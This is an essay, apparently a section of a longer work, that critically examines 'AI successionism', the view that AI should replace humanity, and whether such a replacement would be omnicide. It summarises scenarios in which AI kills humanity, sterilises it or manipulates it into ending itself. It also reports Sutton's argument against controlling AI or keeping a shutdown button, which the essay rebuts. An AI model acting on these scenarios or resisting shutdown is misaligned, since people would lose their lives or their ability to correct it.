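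Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, thinks that this is bound to happen. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no single government and no agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go beyond human intelligence and reach superintelligence.
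4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it is now. His argument shows only that succession would be hard to prevent. States with no common view of the world still agreed to ban biological weapons. The fourth step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people seldom run countries.

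Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to like it. Sutton gives a separate argument for welcoming it. Plants, animals and people are "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AI systems are designed, so their makers can understand and change them, and the systems may later design others. He ranks the change from replication to design with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. In his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends that people embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

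Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has organised symposia on what he calls the "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes a definition of this successor as a being that would surpass all of humanity in ability, intelligence, power to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. A magazine report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes one of his gatherings, held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks the successor should be so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to leave the future of life to it rather than to humanity.

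By using the word "subsequently", Faggella's definition assumes that moral value follows from ability. People do not normally think that a brilliant surgeon's life is worth more than her patient's, or that a newborn baby's life is worth less because the baby has almost no abilities.

*The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a later symposium in New York, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told one speaker, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel also describes effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon started in 2022. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and says it has no particular allegiance to biological bodies.

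Google's co-founder Larry Page held a similar view by 2015. At a birthday party for Elon Musk that year, Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of his own species. Musk may since have changed his mind. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collects reactions from readers who took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

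The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Futurism also quotes, thinks that few people hold such beliefs but that those who do occupy "stations of great influence". This seems right, but nobody has a reliable count, and attending a symposium does not make someone a believer.

### Succession, handover and killing

A person can want AI to govern the world without wanting people to disappear. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Critics call this position "handoverism". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company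 supports it, but Williams argues that his writings suggest otherwise.

A permanent handover might still be a serious wrong. It would probably violate Jonas's rule, which protects "genuine human life", because people would no longer decide their own future. But it would not be omnicide, since people would still be alive.

Others want human beings to change into something else. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, contrasts people who would build separate machines to displace us with people who hope to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers. The investor Peter Thiel seems closer to the second group. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes an exchange in which a *New York Times* columnist asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that the columnist remarked on it. He eventually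 said yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically.

Torres also distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which ordinary people would live alongside their successors, from a "replacement view", in which they would not. Torres thinks coexistence would soon turn into replacement, because the successors would have no use for people who consumed resources they wanted. This is a prediction about beings that do not exist yet, and people's treatment of animals is mixed evidence for it. People have driven many species they had no use for to extinction, but they have also spent a great deal of money on saving others.

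Very few people who favour human extinction support killing. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that coming into existence always harms a person, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children. Torres names the Gaia Liberation Front as an exception, because it urged radicals to exterminate humanity with several engineered diseases. The group wanted to protect nature and had no interest in AI.

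Sutton's position is harder to classify. A *Wall Street Journal* writer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Yet he told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which rules out a massacre.

### Who calls it omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply the word "omnicide" directly to AI. They use it for events that kill all or almost all humans, and they sort these events by who, if anyone, intended to kill. They give a story for each of five possibilities:

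- **Nobody:** machines come to dominate the economy and politics. Covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and most people starve.
- **States:** governments program drone fleets to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and a border clash grows into a world war.
- **Institutions:** a robotics company at war with governments releases a disease, having kept a vaccine for its own staff.
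- **Individuals:** small groups who want everyone dead rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works.
- **AI:** systems that no longer need people to run the economy begin using them as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it grew out of any intention to kill, even to kill only a few people. They borrow this from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. The rule keeps their categories clear, but it groups a general who meant to destroy an enemy army with a terrorist who wanted to end humanity. It would also make almost any nuclear war that killed everyone an intentional omnicide. Their own example of an unintentional omnicide doesn't quite fit the rule, because the machines in it kill human protesters "as pests".

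People can use the word "omnicide" without believing the event is likely. Torres defines it as the "murder of everyone" and discusses a superintelligence that commits it, but is very sceptical that this will happen.

Opponents usually reject the fear that AI will kill everyone, rather than the word "omnicide". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from data centres and the use of AI in war while executives grow rich. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others. Both may be right about present harms, but those harms are poor evidence against the danger of extinction. Two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories also begin with the kinds of conflict between people that worry Franzen.

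### What counts as humanity

A harder dispute concerns the word "humanity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the long-term future, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants are not biological. Torres works out what follows:

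1. Humanity is extinct if some of its members existed at an earlier time and none exist at a later time.
2. A superintelligent AI built on Earth would be Earth-originating intelligent life, so on Bostrom's definition it would belong to humanity.
3. If this AI killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, a member of humanity would still exist.
4. Human extinction would therefore not have occurred.

The same conclusion follows from Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the AI has enough moral status and counts as a descendant. Torres remarks that the killing would then be "more like genocide than omnicide", because it would destroy one part of humanity and leave another.

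The two definitions can lead to different judgments. Suppose an AI has no experiences and its only goal is to make paperclips. It might pass Bostrom's test, if a machine can count as life, but it would fail the other. Bostrom would still be concerned about such a future, since he has a separate category for disasters that permanently destroy the potential of intelligent life.

There is a good case for a broad definition. Over a million years, ordinary evolution might turn our descendants into a different species. On the narrow definition, humanity would then be extinct, even though every generation had raised its children and nobody had done anything wrong. Species membership also seems a poor guide to how we should treat someone. If a few Neanderthals had survived, killing one would be murder. Most of what Schell valued in mankind, such as the ability to make art and pass on knowledge, does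 not depend on a particular set of genes.

Critics reply that the broad definition ignores how the successors came to exist. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that our evolution from apes was no disaster, but describes an imaginary history in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but they did not descend from the chimpanzees.

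This example shows that being better than someone is different from being their descendant. It works less well against machines that people made on purpose and that learned from human writing, since they have some claim to be our offspring. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) tries to distinguish humans from "posthumans" without assuming a human essence, by asking whether a being still belongs to the network of people, institutions and technologies that makes up human society. By this standard, an AI that works alongside people might belong, but it would cut itself off if it destroyed everyone else in the network.

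Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as part of humanity. People can choose how to use a word, but calling a stranger my son would not give us a shared past or excuse him if he killed my other children. Patel made the related point that Nazis were human too, and nobody would be happy to give them power for that reason.

The broad definition can also hide a disagreement. Two people may both say they want to prevent human extinction even though one of them would happily see *Homo sapiens* disappear. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* argues that this is common in Silicon Valley. Greaves and MacAskill state their definition openly, so this criticism applies more to people who use the broad sense without saying so.

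The narrow sense of "human" is better for judging omnicide. If an AI kills more than eight billion people, counting the AI as human can affect how we describe the world that remains, but it doesn't change the number of victims. "Genocide" would be a poor legal substitute for "omnicide" because the Genocide Convention's list of protected groups doesn't include the human species.

Copying minds into computers poses a difficulty for the narrow sense of omnicide. If everyone chose to have their brain scanned by a process that destroys the body, nobody would have died if each copy were the same person as the original, but everyone would have died, despite expecting to wake up, if the copies were only good likenesses. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether such a copy would be the same person, so it would be reckless for all of humanity to be scanned at once.

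### Four cases

Anders, Somerville, Schell and McKinnon give four tests for judging a replacement. The table applies each test to four cases in which AI systems continue and human beings do not.

| Case | Somerville: did someone kill everyone? | Anders: did people build what they could not answer for? | Schell: has the human line ended? | McKinnon: was the conduct intentional or reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
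| 1. An AI kills everyone against its makers' wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reckless, if the makers knew of the danger |
| 2. The makers intend the killing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intentional |
| 3. Nobody kills anyone, but births cease | No | Probably | Yes | It depends on why births ceased |
| 4. Every living adult agrees to the third case | No | Unclear | Yes | Intentional, but not an offence |

**An AI kills everyone against its makers' wishes.** Somerville wrote of "some humans killing all humans", but here a machine does the killing. That makes no difference if the AI is only a tool, just as people who set a bomb are still to blame when the fuse detonates it. The makers' role is less clear if the AI chooses its own goals, because we don't usually say that a murderer's parents committed the murder. But unlike parents, the makers design the AI, test it and sell access to it, so they are more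 like someone who breeds a dangerous animal and lets it out. Their action leads to the deaths, so the case counts as omnicide in the broad sense, which requires no particular state of mind.

Anders's account fits the replacement of humanity by AI even better than it fits the bomb. A nuclear attack needs at least one person to give an order, but the work of thousands of engineers, investors and customers on AI could end in a decision that no person made or even understood. The Promethean gap between what people can make and what they can imagine would then be at its widest.

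McKinnon's test depends on what the makers knew. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen reports both statements, though he does not share the fear. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 830 million expected deaths. An executive who believed the risk was that high and carried on without very strong reasons would be reckless in McKinnon's sense.

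The executive could answer that a less careful company would build the same system anyway, so stopping would only make the outcome worse. Governments defend nuclear deterrence in much the same way, and both defences need the same kind of evidence. The executive could also answer that the danger isn't real. If Franzen is right, the companies' conduct is not capable of bringing about near extinction, whatever their employees fear. But those fears would still count against any employee who ignored them.

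**The makers intend the killing.** All the tests condemn this, even if the AI would be a worthy successor. But a further-loss view, which treats extinction as worse than mass killing, needs a separate rule against murder, because without one it could justify mass killing for the sake of future lives. By one estimate that Torres cites, at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could eventually live in the universe, compared with the eight billion people alive today. If an AI that killed us would also create those people, simple addition would favour the killing. Greaves and MacAskill do not argue for anything of the kind.

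**Nobody kills anyone, but births cease.** Critch and Tsimerman leave this case out because they are concerned with killing, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. As a matter of definition they are right, since omnicide requires deaths. Whether the case is wrong depends on why people stop having children:

- An AI might secretly make everyone sterile, as the llamas did to the chimpanzees. The law on genocide already treats measures intended to prevent births as a way of destroying a group, so killing is not the only way to commit a grave crime of this kind.
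- Machines might take so much of the economy that few people could afford a family. Nobody would need to intend this, but a government that saw it coming and did nothing could be reckless.
- People might simply prefer the company of machines. This would be sad for anyone who wanted grandchildren, but it is difficult to name a culprit.
- An AI might persuade everyone that having children is wrong. In Torres's example, it convinces people of Benatar's argument, and humanity dies out over about 120 years.

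On the equivalence view, persuasion is harmless if the arguments are good and nobody is under pressure. Torres's example gives the AI a "superpower" of social manipulation, which makes those conditions hard to meet, because a person who can't tell whether an argument is sound or merely irresistible has not freely accepted it.

The last generation might suffer less with AI than without it. Benatar worried that the final people on Earth could have miserable lives because nobody younger would be there to grow food or nurse them, but machines could do both. This removes one ordinary objection to a childless world and leaves Schell's as almost the only one.

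The tests differ most sharply when every living adult agrees to the replacement. Under Somerville's test, it is not omnicide. On McKinnon's question about intention, the answer is clearly yes, because the adults mean to let humanity end, but they do not commit the offence she defines, because they violate nobody's right to security. For Schell, their agreement makes no difference, because the people who would otherwise be born have not agreed.

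If denying life to Schell's unborn people wrongs them, filling the world with machines does not compensate them. A critic who relies on this argument should therefore oppose a peaceful replacement by machines as strongly as a childless world without them. A critic who relies on Schell's worry about the common world can oppose replacement less strongly, because someone would be left to inherit that world.

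Unanimous agreement is also much less likely than it sounds. If even a few thousand people refused, they could have children and humanity would probably continue. To complete the plan, the others would have to stop them, and the replacement would no longer be peaceful. The agreement would also have to last for decades, as each child already alive grew up and decided whether to join.

A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now. That objection is fair in the fourth case as described. If every adult really understood the choice and made it freely, "omnicide" would be the wrong word, and it would be hard to say whom they had wronged. But this does not support anyone building a successor today, because nobody has asked the rest of humanity.

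### Shame at being born

Anders would have asked why people might agree. In the first essay of *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956), he describes visiting an exhibition of new machines with a friend, T., during his exile in California. T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed to bring such clumsy, old-fashioned tools before machines that worked so perfectly.

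Anders named this feeling "Promethean shame". The Prometheus of legend was proud of what he had achieved, but modern people feel small beside their own products and are ashamed of having been born rather than made. They are accidents of biology who wear out and cannot be replaced with a copy, whereas a machine is carefully designed, can be improved in the next model and can be replaced with an identical one if it breaks. Anders saw that people might respond by trying to become more like machines, or by siding with the machines against themselves.

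Sutton's contrast between replicated and designed beings closely resembles this. He too sees being designed as an advance on being born, though he speaks of pride where Anders spoke of shame. The two feelings are compatible, since people can be proud of their inventions and ashamed of themselves. Sutton told Patel that humanity's record was far from perfect and that he thought the current situation was "pretty bad".

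*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) gives a more recent explanation. People who build AI may want to think of themselves as good while believing that their work could end humanity. They can relieve this tension by deciding, for instance, that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build AI first. A less common solution is successionism, which holds that replacing humanity is no tragedy because humanity is not worth much or because its heirs will be splendid.

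Neither explanation shows that successionists are wrong. A belief can be comforting and true, and natural selection could just as easily explain why the rest of us are so attached to our own species. Anders and Kulveit do, however, give a reason to be careful about consent. If people agreed to disappear because they felt inferior to a machine, or because the machine's makers had told them for years that they were obsolete, their agreement would count for much less. So even the fourth case does not clearly pass Anders's test.

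### Would a successor be a survivor?

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave buildings and books but nobody to use them. An AI successor might read the books, prove theorems and compose music. This is the main reason to think replacement by AI would be less bad than nuclear omnicide, and the older writers did not have to consider it.

Schell warned that people who try to picture the end of mankind easily imagine a surviving spectator who looks at the empty Earth, which makes the scene seem less final than it would be. Sutton makes a similar mistake when he invites people to set aside their human point of view and "take the point of view of the universe". The universe has no point of view, and as far as anyone knows, the idea that AI is a great stage in cosmic history has come only from human beings and the machines they trained on human writing.

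Unlike Schell's imaginary spectator, a real successor would exist. But it would be a survivor in the sense that matters only if it could experience something. Faggella's argument also depends on the successor being conscious. He told the New York symposium that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is the torch. If AI can carry the flame much further than people can, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

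If AI has no experiences, replacing humanity with it would end consciousness. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that no machine without a metabolism has experiences. At best, it would be a "Hollow Simulation" that people mistake for a living presence. The argument rests on idealism, the view that mind is more basic than matter, which many philosophers reject. But nobody has shown that an AI would be conscious either. Someone who values consciousness above all else should be very reluctant to risk all of it while the question is unsettled.

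The successor's goals matter as well. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a pessimistic story in which an AI turns the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art, has no interest in philosophy and erases all records of human history because the atoms that store them are useful. The case most like a nuclear war, in which an AI kills everyone against its makers' wishes, offers the least hope of a worthy successor, because that AI would already have ignored what its makers cared about most.

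Some writers value a successor only as insurance. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should protect them from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity, they think a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on might be useful. The critic with the llamas agrees that building a worthy successor would make sense if extinction were nearly inevitable. *Eigenism* (2026) recommends storing private writings, cultural works and biological records so that future minds can understand us, but it also condemns reckless AI development.

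Successionists want more than insurance, because they think a better being has a better claim to the future. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he used to agree and still finds the case compelling. He writes that there is nothing physically special about human beings and no scientific reason why they must always be superior to machines. Both statements are probably true, but they don't support replacement, just as being stronger, cleverer or kinder than I am doesn't entitle anyone to my house.

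Schell refused to rank any ideal above mankind, because justice, liberty and beauty all need living people. Successionists can answer that intelligence and happiness would need only living minds, which machines could have. This is a fair reply to Schell, who assumed that human beings were the only known source of value. A critic could respond that value is always value to someone. That is a good objection to people who speak of serving the universe, because the universe can't value anything, but it does not exclude conscious machines, since things could have value to them.

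A better answer is that conscious machines could exist without humanity disappearing. If Faggella wants the flame to spread across the galaxy, leaving one small planet to human beings would barely limit that spread. Machine and human minds would then both exist, and the common world would still include the people who made it. Only someone who thinks human lives are bad in themselves has a reason to prefer the galaxy without them.

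Sutton might object that people could be safe only if they controlled the machines. He has argued that it is unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He also compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would not, but they do teach their children not to kill people, and they expect the police to stop a grown child who tries. Few people would call that slavery, and an AI that could not accept the same rule would not deserve to be called humanity's successor.
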